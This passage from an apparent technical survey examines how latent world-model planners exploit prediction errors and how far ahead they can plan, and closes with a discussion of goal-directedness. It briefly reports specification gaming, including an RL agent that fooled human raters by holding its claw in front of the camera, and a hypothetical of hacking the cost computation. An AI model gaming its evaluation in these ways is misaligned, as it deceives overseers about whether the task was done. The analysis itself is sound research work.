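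Here $y_g$ contains the $D$ target quantities, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. A plan gets a low total cost only if its predicted outcome is close to the goal in latent space and the quantities decoded from that outcome are close to their targets.

This penalty mainly addresses cost error. If two scenes have similar latent states but the decoder can tell them apart, the penalty removes the ambiguity. It offers little protection when the predictor is wrong. For example, if the model predicts that the agent passes through a wall, the decoder reads a position on the far side, and both terms are low. The LEAP paper notes that the penalty does not keep the predicted states within the range of the training data.

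The full LEAP system succeeded in an average of 94.8% of trials across PushT, Cube, Reacher and TwoRoom, compared with 77.5% for CEM with the same LeWM models. Most of this gain came from parts of LEAP other than the penalty. In a separate test with 50 trials per task, LEAP succeeded in 91.0% of trials without the penalty and 96.5% with it, a difference of two to three successes per task.

LEAP differs from CEM in several other ways that could explain the rest. It starts from a plan proposed by a network trained on expert actions, improves it with L-BFGS (a gradient method that also estimates curvature), and then clips the actions to the permitted range. On Cube, where it succeeded in every trial, it improved only a single proposal. Without the success rate of the unimproved proposals, it is hard to tell how much the search contributed.

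The penalty adds almost no planning time, but it requires numerical goal values as well as a goal image. When the penalty's weight $\lambda$ was 1 or 3 instead of 10, success on Reacher fell to 68%, below the 86% without any penalty.

### Restricting the search to plausible plans

A planner can also avoid many adversarial plans by never considering them. Chahe and Zhou's planner does this by starting its search from Octo's proposals and keeping the standard deviation small. When the world model cannot distinguish between plans, however, the result depends almost entirely on the proposals. In one of their failure cases, Octo was told to "follow the building" in a scene with several buildings and headed for the wrong one. The world model couldn't help correct this because it predicted nearly the same latent state for every action, much like model A above. The planner still got closer to the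 recorded route than a search without proposals, but it stopped short of the recorded end point.

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a policy control the robot by default and uses planning only to correct it. A learned value function estimates from the current state how close the policy is to completing the task. If the estimate indicates that the policy is no longer making progress, CEM searches for a short correction that leads to a state from which the policy is likely to succeed, and then the policy resumes control.

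The search starts from the policy's own action sequence and varies it in ways that resemble recorded behaviour. Ordinary CEM initially varies every number independently, which produces jerky movements that rarely occur in the data. Crosby and colleagues instead compute how the numbers in recorded action sequences vary together. For one policy, a sequence has 60 numbers, but 13 directions account for 98% of the variation, so they sample only along those 13:

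$$a = a_{\text{policy}} + s\, V \Lambda^{1/2} \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{13}).$$

The columns of $V$ are the 13 directions, $\Lambda$ contains the variance along each, and $s = 0.6$ makes the variations somewhat smaller than in the recordings. Searching over 13 numbers instead of 60 is also easier. Each number moves 0.49 standard deviations towards lower cost per iteration, instead of 0.23, by the rough estimate given earlier for CEM.

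Crosby and colleagues tested the system on ten simulated manipulation tasks, after shifting the objects and the arm's starting pose to make the policy fail more often. The policy alone succeeded 72.6% of the time and the complete system 81.5%, with 300 trials per task. On a real Franka arm with a different policy, success rose from 40% to 60%. A planning cycle took about a tenth of a second. Neither test measured the effect of the restricted search separately, so the results don't show how much exploitation it prevents. Crosby and colleagues say it reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

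The system needs a policy that already works much of the time. In the simulations, it also needed 200 labelled attempts per task to learn the value function. Crosby and colleagues also trained the world model on recordings of varied, aimless behaviour, because the policy's own attempts cover too few actions.

### The price of staying near the data

Penalties for unfamiliar plans don't distinguish plans that exploit model errors from valid plans that are rare in the training data. Suppose that, in the Wall task, 99% of recorded trajectories stay in one room, 1% use the door, and only one in 10,000 drives into the wall as an adversarial plan would. If the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of these frequencies, it is about 0.01 for staying in the room, 4.6 for using the door and 9.2 for driving into the wall, so it discourages the valid route through the door as well as the adversarial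 plan.

| Plan | Predicted cost | Penalty | Total, $\beta = 0$ | Total, $\beta = 0.1$ | Total, $\beta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in front of the wall | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |
| Use the door | 0.2 | 4.61 | 0.20 | **0.66** | 1.58 |
| Drive "through" the wall | 0.0 | 9.21 | **0.00** | 0.92 | 2.76 |

Without a penalty, the planner exploits the model's errors. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, it goes through the door, but with $\beta = 0.3$ it stays in the first room because crossings are too unusual in the recordings. Only weights between about 0.04 and 0.17 give the right plan, and this range depends on how often the recordings include crossings. If they include none, the penalty could rule out using the door altogether.

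An ensemble can be more permissive because its members' predictions may agree even in a new situation. If all the members have learned how the agent moves in open space, they can make similar predictions for a new route across a room. But this helps only if the models generalize correctly. Retraining on planned trajectories also avoids the restriction by adding the unfamiliar plans to the data, but the agent must first execute them.

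Tian and colleagues observed the trade-off on TwoRoom, where limiting actions to the training range prevented most adversarial plans but lowered the overall success rate. Other tests can miss this trade-off. For example, Chahe and Zhou measured how closely a plan follows the recorded route, so a better route that nobody took would count as an error. The LEAP paper illustrates exploitation with a CEM search on PushT that reached a lower latent cost than the expert's plan while its actions moved away from the expert's. This is reason to suspect the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan fails.

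In a more direct comparison on Cube, Qiu and colleagues tested both AD-WM and INTACT, another group's model, which can output actions directly, search with CEM, or combine the two. They moved the cube by increasing amounts from its recorded position. At the largest displacement, 72% of the starting positions were farther from the training data than 95% of a reference set of training states.

| Starting position | INTACT, direct output | INTACT, output plus CEM | INTACT, CEM only | AD-WM, CEM only |
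|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starts | 98.7% | 94.7% | 74.7% | 90.7% |
| Difficult starts, cube not displaced | 99.3% | 78.7% | 20.0% | 74.0% |
| Displaced by up to 0.02 | 88.7% | 56.0% | 13.3% | 56.0% |
| Displaced by up to 0.03 | 35.3% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Displaced by up to 0.04 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 3.3% | 25.3% |

Near the training data, INTACT's direct output was almost perfect, and adding a CEM search made it worse. This would be expected if CEM replaced good actions with plans that had lower predicted costs but were not actually better. With the cube displaced by up to 0.04, the direct output failed nine times out of ten, and AD-WM did best despite searching without learned proposals. The two models also differ in their training, so the search may not be the reason for AD-WM's lead. When both methods used INTACT's model, CEM alone did worse than the direct output at every distance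 from the training data.

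## How much does replanning correct, and how far ahead can these systems plan?

None of the remedies described so far removes every bad plan. Replanning limits how long the robot follows one, because each new search starts from a real image instead of a predicted state, which discards the accumulated prediction error. But the next search uses the same model and cost, so it can repeat the same mistake.

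### What a new observation corrects

Replanning works best against errors that shrink as the robot approaches its goal. V-JEPA 2-AC's errors in direction were about 1.6 cm for movements of 5 cm, or 32%. If a robot starts 10 cm from its goal and misses by 32% of every movement, it is 3.2 cm away after the first movement, 1.0 cm after the second and 0.3 cm after the third.

If the error is larger, it matters how much of each plan the agent executes. In the mislabelled Wall data, the agent moves twice as far as the model predicts. An agent 10 units from its goal that executes a whole plan ends up 10 units beyond the goal, and the next plan takes it back to where it started. If it executes only the first fifth of each plan, it first moves 4 units instead of the predicted 2, which leaves 6 units to the goal, then 3.6 and 2.2 after the next two plans. In Tian and colleagues' tests, replanning raised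 CEM's success on Wall from 39% to 88%, although the replanning protocol also limited each search to 10 iterations.

Replanning does not remove a constant prediction error. If the model always predicts a position 1 cm too far to the right, the robot settles 1 cm to the left of the goal, because the model predicts that staying there will put it exactly at the goal.

Replanning also cannot correct an irreversible mistake, such as pushing a cube off the table. If each of 25 decisions carries an independent 2% risk of such a mistake, the robot avoids them all in only about 60% of trials.

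Other model errors lead every search to the same bad plan. Suppose the model predicts that the agent in Wall can drive through the wall. The new image shows the agent still in front of the wall, but the next search sends the agent forward again. Results in *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) fit this pattern. When they tested planners on unfamiliar objects and altered images, success with a fixed model often levelled off early, even though the agent could replan up to 30 times.

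Replanning can repeatedly delay progress toward the goal. Suppose a planner looks ten steps ahead, scores only the final state, and executes five steps. A plan that waits five steps and then moves to the goal scores as well as one that moves immediately. The robot may wait five steps, replan, and wait again. This may be one reason Vesessook and Yang got better results by scoring the state at the end of the executed steps. They also report large improvements from costs that count every step.

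### How fast prediction errors can grow

How much error a new observation removes depends on how quickly errors accumulate in a rollout. A standard bound on this accumulation assumes that the predictor's error after one step from a real latent state is at most $d$. It also assumes that, for the same action, one prediction step multiplies the distance between two latent states by at most $L$, the predictor's Lipschitz constant.

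Let $e_t$ be the distance between the predicted and the real latent state after $t$ steps, with $e_0 = 0$. By the triangle inequality,

$$e_t \;\le\; \lVert \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t) - \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t) \rVert + \lVert \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert \;\le\; L\,e_{t-1} + d.$$

The first term is the old error, stretched by the predictor, and the second is the new error. Applying this $H$ times gives

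$$e_H \;\le\; d\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = d\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1} \quad (L \neq 1).$$

| Predictor steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4.1\,d$ | $5\,d$ | $6.1\,d$ |
| 25 | $9.3\,d$ | $25\,d$ | $98\,d$ |
| 50 | $9.9\,d$ | $50\,d$ | $1{,}164\,d$ |

The predicted distance to the goal can be wrong by as much as $e_H$, so one plan is certain to be better than another only if their predicted distances differ by more than $2e_H$. With $L = 1.1$ and $d = 0.01$, $2e_H$ is 0.12 after 5 steps, 2.0 after 25 and 23 after 50.

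Replanning every 5 steps keeps the error on the executed part of the plan below $6.1\,d$. The choice between plans is less reliable, because a planner with a 25-step horizon still compares predictions 25 steps ahead. Predicting the result of several actions in one step helps. LeWM covers 25 actions in five predictor steps, so its bound would be $6.1\,d$ instead of $98\,d$, although $d$ may be larger for a block of five actions than for one.

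The bound describes the worst case, and real errors can partly cancel out. *Lifting Embodied World Models for Planning and Control* (2026) reports that when a world model called DexWM predicted two seconds ahead, its average error was 0.818 in a single step, 0.868 in four steps and 0.994 in eight. The error was therefore only about a fifth higher with eight steps than with one.

A second theoretical result also suggests slower growth. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the planner's regret, which is how much less likely its plan is to reach the goal than the best plan. The bound for $T$ steps is about $T$ times the bound for one step. The proof assumes that each action has a single possible outcome and that the search finds the plan with the lowest predicted cost. It also uses a training loss chosen for the analysis. Regret is a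 difference between probabilities and can't exceed 1, so the bound may be uninformative for large $T$.

### Training on longer rollouts

A predictor trained to predict only one step ahead always receives encoded real images as input during training, but during planning it receives its own slightly wrong outputs. Designers can reduce this mismatch by feeding the predictor's outputs back to it during training and penalizing errors at later steps too.

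Terver and colleagues found that this makes the first step less accurate but longer rollouts more stable. The best length was two steps in simulation and six on real robot data.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows how large the trade-off between short-term and long-term accuracy can be, though its learned simulator of a four-legged robot is not a JEPA. A version trained to predict one step ahead had 14% less error after one step than a version trained on eight-step rollouts, but 1.8 times as much after 24 steps and 5.4 times as much after 368 steps, or about seven seconds. Choosing between them by one-step error would therefore give the worse model for planning.

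### When the goal lies beyond the rollout

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how far ahead such models can guide the choice of actions. They trained predictors on top of five frozen image and video encoders and tested them mostly on Metaworld. They varied the encoder, the size of the predictor, and the lengths of the rollouts used for training and for planning. They also replaced the model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly.

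Their main measurement uses demonstrations by a scripted expert:

1. Pick a moment in a successful demonstration, and take the expert's next actions and 100 random alternatives.
2. Roll out each sequence for $K$ control steps, each of which covers two simulator actions.
3. Score each sequence by how close its predicted states come to the image that the expert reached $\ell$ steps later.
4. Count how many random sequences score better than the expert's.

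The ranking counts as reliable if, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences beat the expert. The plannable range is the largest tested $\ell$ that meets this condition. With five-step rollouts, the range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder. The expert needs 16 to 53 steps to finish a task.

The table shows the percentage of random sequences that beat the expert's, averaged over four tasks with doors and drawers, for the encoder V-JEPA 2.1.

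| Rollout length $K$ | Target 5 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead | 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 32.9% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 15.7% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the target lies far beyond the rollout, all plans end at a similar distance from it. On one task with five-step rollouts, the best random plan scored 40% below the average when the target was five steps ahead, but only 3% below when it was twenty steps ahead. The score can also be misleading. When the target for closing a drawer was twenty steps ahead, about three-quarters of the random plans scored better than the expert's, probably because the useful first movements did not bring the scene closer to the target.

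A predictor with 81 times as many parameters predicted more accurately but had the same range. Training on five-step instead of one-step rollouts extended the range from five to ten steps for V-JEPA 2.1, and training on longer rollouts did not extend it further. Sampling ten times as many plans did not help on three tasks that the planner always failed.

With the simulator in place of the learned model, the planner used five-step rollouts and the true distance of the hand and the objects from their target positions. It succeeded in 92% of trials when targets were five steps ahead and 41% when they were twenty steps ahead. With the learned model, it reached 40% on the more distant targets. The simulator makes no prediction errors, so the drop from 92% to 41% is mainly due to cost error. Straight-line distance at the end of a short rollout does not measure progress towards a distant goal.

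Model error matters more once the rollout is long enough. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps ahead, extending the rollout from five to twenty steps raised success from 17% to 37% with the learned model and from 4% to 55% with the simulator. The two planners used different distance measures, so prediction error may explain only part of the gap between them.

Alrasheed and colleagues then let the planner control the arm in sixteen tasks. In the versions without new images, the planner still searched again after every step, but from its own predicted state, so the comparison isolates the value of observing what happened.

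| Target | Rollout length | New images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the finished task | 5 | no | 23% |
| Image of the finished task | 5 | yes | 30% |
| Image of the finished task | 30 | no | 36% |
| Image of the finished task | 30, fewer samples | yes | 47% |
| Image of the finished task | 30 | yes | 52% |
| Expert's image 5 steps ahead | 5 | yes | 76% |

New images raised success by 7 percentage points with the short rollout and 16 with the long one. An accurate starting point is of limited use if the rollout is too short to show which direction leads to the goal. The row with fewer samples used as much computation as the short rollouts, so looking further ahead helped even without extra computation.

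The nearby targets helped most, but they were images of an expert solving the same task from the same starting position, which a robot would not have for a new task. The ranking test is also easier than real planning, because random plans are poor alternatives to the expert's. When the alternatives were the expert's own actions with a little noise added, 25% of them ranked above the expert's actions at a twenty-step rollout. CEM has to distinguish between plans this similar late in a search.

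Recordings from real robots suggest a similar limit. In BridgeData V2, a collection of robot-arm demonstrations, the ranges were zero to five frames, or at most one second. The released V-JEPA 2-AC model favoured the recorded action when the target was one frame ahead but did little better than chance at ten frames. It had not been trained on this robot, and nobody executed the plans.

Extending the rollout until it reaches the goal is only a partial solution, because longer plans are harder to search for. GRASP did best on long plans, but it solved about one in ten PushT tasks that needed 80 actions.

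### Subgoals from a second, slower model

The alternative is to plan toward a closer target. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network to LeWM that predicts what the latent state should be 25 time steps later if the task is going well. This network was trained on successful PushT demonstrations and receives no actions or goal image. CEM searches for actions that lead to the predicted state, the robot executes them, and the second network predicts the next subgoal.

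One tested version outputs a single prediction, and the other generates subgoals by diffusion, gradually turning noise into a plausible latent state. Each figure is based on 256 trials.

| Planner | Last 25 steps of the task | Last 75 steps | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM with goal image | 94.5% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| FF-JEPA, single prediction | 77.0% | 88.7% | 81.3% |
| FF-JEPA, diffusion | 96.1% | 91.8% | 82.4% |

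All three rows use the same LeWM world model, so the model was accurate enough for the long task when it had nearby targets. But the second network also adds knowledge of the task, because it always predicts progress towards the one block position where the demonstrations end. A different goal would require new demonstrations, which removes much of the flexibility that distinguishes planning from a learned policy. The dataset can be small, however, since 200 selected demonstrations were enough for 76.2% success from random starts.

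Giving the planner more than about 250 steps hardly helped, which suggests that the remaining failures came from bad subgoals. Some predicted subgoals did not show the agent. In another failure, the subgoal looked correct, but the agent left the permitted area and never returned, even though the system kept replanning.

Other methods find subgoals without a network trained only on successes. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) connects images from the training data into a graph, computes the shortest path to the goal, and uses an image a few moves ahead on that path as the subgoal. This allows any goal that the training data contains a route to. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains several world models together, with the higher levels predicting further ahead and supplying subgoals to the lower ones. It outperformed single-level planning with less computation, but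 it was not tested on controlling a physical robot.

### Updating the model during execution

Subgoals don't correct a model that makes the same mistake in every search. AdaJEPA therefore trains the model a little after each part of a plan:

1. Plan with the current model and execute five actions.
2. Compare the predicted latent state with the encoding of the new image.
3. Take one gradient step that reduces this error on the five most recent transitions, changing only a few layers of the encoder and predictor.
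4. Plan again with the updated model.

The method needs no rewards or demonstrations, because the new image shows what the model should have predicted. After each trial, the system restores its original weights. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) contrasts this with JEPA-TTT, which carries what it has learned into later trials.

The gains were largest where the original model was poor. In mazes with new layouts, gradient-based planning succeeded in 53.3% of trials with the original model and 66.0% with the standard update. Updating the predictor's first layer instead of its last raised this to 78.7%. With CEM, the corresponding figures were 49.3%, 55.3% and 70.7%. Wang and colleagues compared the layers on these same mazes, so the best result may overstate how well the method would work in others. The update made almost no difference in a familiar maze with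 normal physics. It added at most 0.03 seconds to each replan.

The update can correct an error only after the robot has encountered it, so it cannot prevent a first irreversible mistake. It also trains the model only to predict, with no information about whether the task is going well. Better prediction therefore may not help the model distinguish scenes that look alike but differ in what matters for the task. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found only modest gains when they changed the colour of the movable block in PushT or of the fixed background T, which serves only as a visual reference. The model had probably relied on colour to distinguish the block from the background T.

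### Planning while the world changes

Most tests stop the simulator while the planner searches, so a slow search has no disadvantage. The DynaGoal benchmark in *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts slow searches at a disadvantage. One set of its tests changes the task during a trial. The target in PushT drifts and then reverses direction, the targets in Reacher and Cube jump to new positions, and the door in TwoRoom keeps moving. In another set, planning and execution together must finish before a deadline. All models had been trained only on the ordinary tasks.

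The Fast-JEPA planner starts from a learned proposal and improves it with two small iterations of CEM. Its predictor predicts the final latent state directly from a complete sequence of actions, instead of feeding its own predictions back step by step. The table compares Fast-JEPA with LeWM and with two versions of INTACT that use the same weights.

| Planner | Planning time | Ordinary tasks | Changing tasks | Deadlines |
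|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM with CEM | about 0.75 s | 82.4% | 1.8% | 12.3% |
| INTACT, direct output | about 0.025 s | 95.6% | 56.3% | 75.3% |
| INTACT with search | about 0.12 s | 96.3% | 35.3% | 58.8% |
| Fast-JEPA | 0.011 to 0.014 s | 96.5% | 73.8% | 87.7% |

Adding a search to INTACT slightly improved its success on the ordinary tasks but lowered it in both of the other tests. The deadlines are tight. On Cube, the goal is 25 steps away, each step takes 0.05 seconds, and the deadline is 1.25 seconds. After planning once, LeWM has time for only 9 steps, INTACT with search for 22, and direct INTACT and Fast-JEPA for 24 each. LeWM's 3.3% success on this task is therefore a poor measure of the quality of its plans. Fast-JEPA succeeded more often than direct INTACT, 93.3% to 74.7%, but speed can't explain that difference because both had time for the same number of steps.

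Predicting the final state directly made Fast-JEPA faster but hardly more successful. Zhang and colleagues measured 96.3% success on the ordinary tasks with direct prediction and 96.1% with step-by-step prediction in the same test. Accumulated error apparently did little harm over rollouts of only five predictor steps.

Fast-JEPA still executes 25 actions before it takes a new image. On PushT, it plans for 0.014 seconds and then the robot moves for 2.5 seconds, so the robot could observe and replan much more often than it did in these tests.

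## What goal does such a planner pursue when its model or cost is wrong?

When the agent in Wall overshoots its goal, it could be described as aiming for the goal and misjudging the distance, or as aiming only for a low predicted cost and never for anything in the room. Choosing between these descriptions requires an account of what it takes for a system to have a goal. Some accounts are based on how the system works inside, and others on how well we can predict its behavior by assuming it has that goal.

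### Goals as part of the mechanism

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The definition concerns internal structure, so behaviour alone does not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer because it runs no search, although the person who designed it was one.

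Latent planners clearly qualify as optimizers. CEM, MPPI and gradient descent all search through action sequences, and the objective is the code that computes $\hat C$. Programmers write both the search and the distance formula in a latent planner, whereas Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with networks that learn during training to run their own search, with an objective no programmer chose.

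Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the objective that a search uses from the behavioural objective, which a perfect observer would infer from the system's behaviour. They expect an optimizer's behaviour to look like a coherent attempt to move the world in some direction, but concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The two objectives differ in the Wall planner, whose search uses distance to the goal even though an observer sees the agent drive past the goal.

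*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a narrower definition, under which a system plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The paper's example is PlaNet, a latent planner with a learned reward. What PlaNet's reward model represents would count as a goal only if the model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes. By the same standard, a planner with a goal image has a goal only if a small latent distance reliably indicates some kind of scene, even if it isn't the kind the designer wanted.

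### Goals as predictions of behaviour

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett argues that if this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense. The strategy works modestly for a thermostat and better for a chess computer, which will not take a knight if it "knows" that doing so would lead to the loss of a rook.

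Chess programs also plan by search, but programmers give them the exact rules, so they correctly compute the position after any sequence of moves. A latent planner is like a chess program that learned the rules from recorded games and got some of them wrong.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The observer chooses a utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome. MEG measures how much better the hypothesis that the system optimizes $U$ predicts its choices than a uniform guess does. For a single choice among $n$ plans in a situation $s$, it is

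$$\mathrm{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big], \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a', s]\big)}.$$

The outer average is over the choices $a$ that the system actually makes, and $\pi_\beta$ gives the probability the hypothesis assigned to each. The number $\beta$ describes how competent the supposed optimizer is. At $\beta = 0$ it picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best plan more often. MEG uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the choices best, so a clumsy system can still score above zero.

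The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. $\pi_\beta$ is the most random distribution over choices that achieves a given average utility, so using it adds no assumptions beyond that average. MPPI's weights have the same form, with $1/\tau$ in place of $\beta$ and $-\hat C$ in place of $U$.

In an example by MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting $\beta$ reproduces this probability, so the average log probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50. A uniform guess gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options. The maximum for $n$ options is $\log n$, and a system reaches it only if one option is uniquely best (or uniquely worst)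 and the system always picks it.

Multiplying the utility by a constant does not change the score, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate. This helps with latent costs, whose scale varies between encoders.

### One planner, two scores

Suppose a planner faces many problems, each with four candidate plans, and exactly one of them actually reaches the goal. The planner picks that plan in half of the problems. In the rest, its model mispredicts the outcomes, and it picks each of the other three plans equally often. How goal-directed is the planner?

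Suppose the observer uses the true dynamics and sets $U$ to 1 for the plan that really reaches the goal and 0 for the others. The best prediction then gives the successful plan a probability of $\tfrac12$ and each of the others $\tfrac16$. This corresponds to $\beta = \log 3 \approx 1.1$, because

$$\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + 3} = \frac{3}{6} = \frac12.$$

The score is

$$\tfrac12 \log \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \log \tfrac16 - \log \tfrac14 = -1.24 + 1.39 \approx 0.14 \text{ nats}.$$

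Now suppose the observer uses the planner's own model instead of the true dynamics, and sets $U$ to 1 for the plan that this model predicts will reach the goal. The planner always picks that plan, so the probability that the hypothesis assigns to each choice approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows. The score therefore approaches $\log 1 - \log \tfrac14 = 1.39$ nats, the maximum for four options.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the strength of the evidence for a goal-directed system over a random one. At 0.14 nats per choice, the odds in favour of a goal-directed system take about 21 choices on average to reach 20 to 1. At 1.39 nats, each choice multiplies the odds by four, so three choices are enough to pass 20 to 1.

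The gap between the two scores depends on how often the model misleads the planner.

| Problems in which the planner picks the plan that really reaches the goal | MEG with the true dynamics | MEG with the planner's own model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 1.39 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0% | 0.29 | 1.39 |

In the last row, a planner that never succeeds scores twice as high as one that succeeds half the time. Choosing at random among four plans, one of which succeeds, would give a 25% success rate, so a planner that always misses is predictable too. The best-fitting $\beta$ is negative, as if the planner were avoiding the goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative sign. Even then, the score would not show whether the planner avoids its goal or has a model that always misleads it.

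The constant 1.39 in the right-hand column is evidence only that the search works. Any search that always finds the plan with the lowest predicted cost gets the maximum score for pursuing low predicted cost, however poor its model. MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn that every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed if the observer may choose any utility function over its actions. The planner's cost formula avoids the worst of this problem because it was in the code before anyone saw the planner's choices.

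The choice of utility function determines which faults lower the score. If the utility is $-\hat C$, only search failure lowers the score. If it is $-C$ under the true dynamics, model error also lowers the score. If it is task success $S$, search failure, model error and cost error all lower the score.

Comparing the three scores takes some care, because easier goals also lower the score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region in a small simulated grid from one square to four in each direction, the optimal policy's score for pursuing the true reward fell. More policies did well, so success was weaker evidence of optimization. The pass mark for $S$ would have a similar effect.

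Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such a score cannot be an objective measure, because it reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. They also object that behavioural measures confuse aiming at a goal with being able to reach it. In one example, a mouse searches for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every path is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. A latent planner is in the same position if its goal is so far away that all plans within its horizon end at the same true distance from it.

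The two scores above support Rajcic and Søgaard's point about dependence on a formal model, but the result isn't arbitrary, because anyone can check the number once an observer has specified the dynamics and the utility. They also discuss a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues to estimate a system's capabilities first and then compare its behaviour with the best those capabilities allow. If the predictor counts as part of the planner's capabilities, this comes close to scoring the planner with its own model.

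### Three readings of the oversized actions

In the Wall case, mislabelled data led the model to underestimate how far actions move the agent, and a long search often returned actions that were too large. This behaviour permits at least three readings:

- False belief: the planner pursues the intended goal but has a false belief about how far its actions carry it.
- Low cost: it pursues low predicted cost, and the position in the room matters only because it affects that number.
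- Accurate model: it has a goal only where its model is accurate, so in these trials it has none.

In a simplified version of the case, an agent moves along a line from position 0, and the goal image shows position 10. Each unit of action moves the agent two units, but the model predicts one. The planner therefore chooses actions that add up to 10, and the agent ends at 20. The table shows where each reading predicts the agent will end after various changes.

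| Change | False belief | Low cost | Accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image shows position 6 | 12 | 12 | anywhere but the goal |
| Agent starts at 5 | 15 | 15 | anywhere but the goal |
| Corrected model: 2 units per unit of action | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Worse model: 4 units per unit of action | 5 | 5 | anywhere but the goal |

The accurate-model reading predicts that the agent misses but doesn't explain why it would overshoot rather than stop short. Correcting the labels made the real planner more successful, but all three readings predict this, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. The last row would be a better test. An experimenter could train the model to exaggerate movement by a known factor and check whether the agent stops short by the expected distance.

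The accurate-model reading is useful for someone who only wants to know whether the task will get done, and it is roughly what MEG measures with the true dynamics. However, CEM lost none of its solutions on PointMaze but about half of them on Wall, with the same kind of world model. This reading would strangely imply that the planner has a goal on PointMaze but loses it partway through the search on Wall, even though the algorithm is the same.

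The false-belief and low-cost readings agree in every row because they describe the same computation. An agent that wants the scene in the goal image, and chooses the plan it believes will come closest to it, is minimizing the predicted distance. The readings differ in what should happen when the agent observes its mistakes. According to Dennett, agents normally come to have true beliefs about things they are exposed to. In the simplified case, an agent that executes whole plans swings back and forth between 0 and 20. A rational agent would soon notice that it moves twice as far as expected, but a planner with fixed weights keeps making the same error because each search uses the same model.

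The false-belief reading fits AdaJEPA better than it fits a planner with fixed weights, because AdaJEPA updates its model during execution. For the fixed-weight planner, an observer would have to add that the agent cannot learn from its mistakes, which makes the comparison with a rational agent less apt.

The low-cost reading, that the planner "pursues low predicted cost", correctly describes the search but is misleading as a description of a goal in the world. The planner scores a plan by the scene that its model predicts, so hacking its own computer to make the cost read zero would help only if doing so changed the predicted scene. Read as a goal in the world, the phrase wrongly suggests that the planner would hack the computer anyway.

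Holding a photograph of the goal in front of the camera would be different, because it changes the camera's image without doing the task. If the model predicted the result correctly, the plan's predicted cost and true cost would both be low. Ngo and colleagues describe a similar case from reinforcement learning. An agent that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera, and the people rating its behaviour thought it had grasped the ball.

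The false-belief reading also makes the intended goal seem more definite than it is. A goal image for PushT shows both the agent and the block, but a user may care only about the block. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that it is generally hard to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or that same goal with an extra condition. In a latent planner, the encoder determines which conditions the goal includes, because every difference it encodes adds to the cost.

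### Errors that the search selects

One objection to the false-belief reading is that the planner's errors look more like wishful thinking than honest mistakes. The planner compares many predictions and acts on the one that looks best for its goal, which is often one that happens to be wrong. Ordinary false beliefs don't depend on a goal in this way. Someone who misremembers the distance to the station will misremember it whether or not they want to go there.

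The optimizer's curse is a better comparison than wishful thinking, because the predictor does not receive the goal image. Its prediction for a given start and plan is the same whatever the goal, and the goal affects only which prediction the planner acts on. Similarly, a homeowner who picks the lowest of many quotes may well pick one that leaves out the roof, even though the homeowner's wishes did not influence any of the builders.

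Dennett holds that a true believer mainly believes truths. A planner whose model correctly predicts the outcomes of 990 of 1,000 plans does well by that standard, but it may act on one of the ten false predictions.

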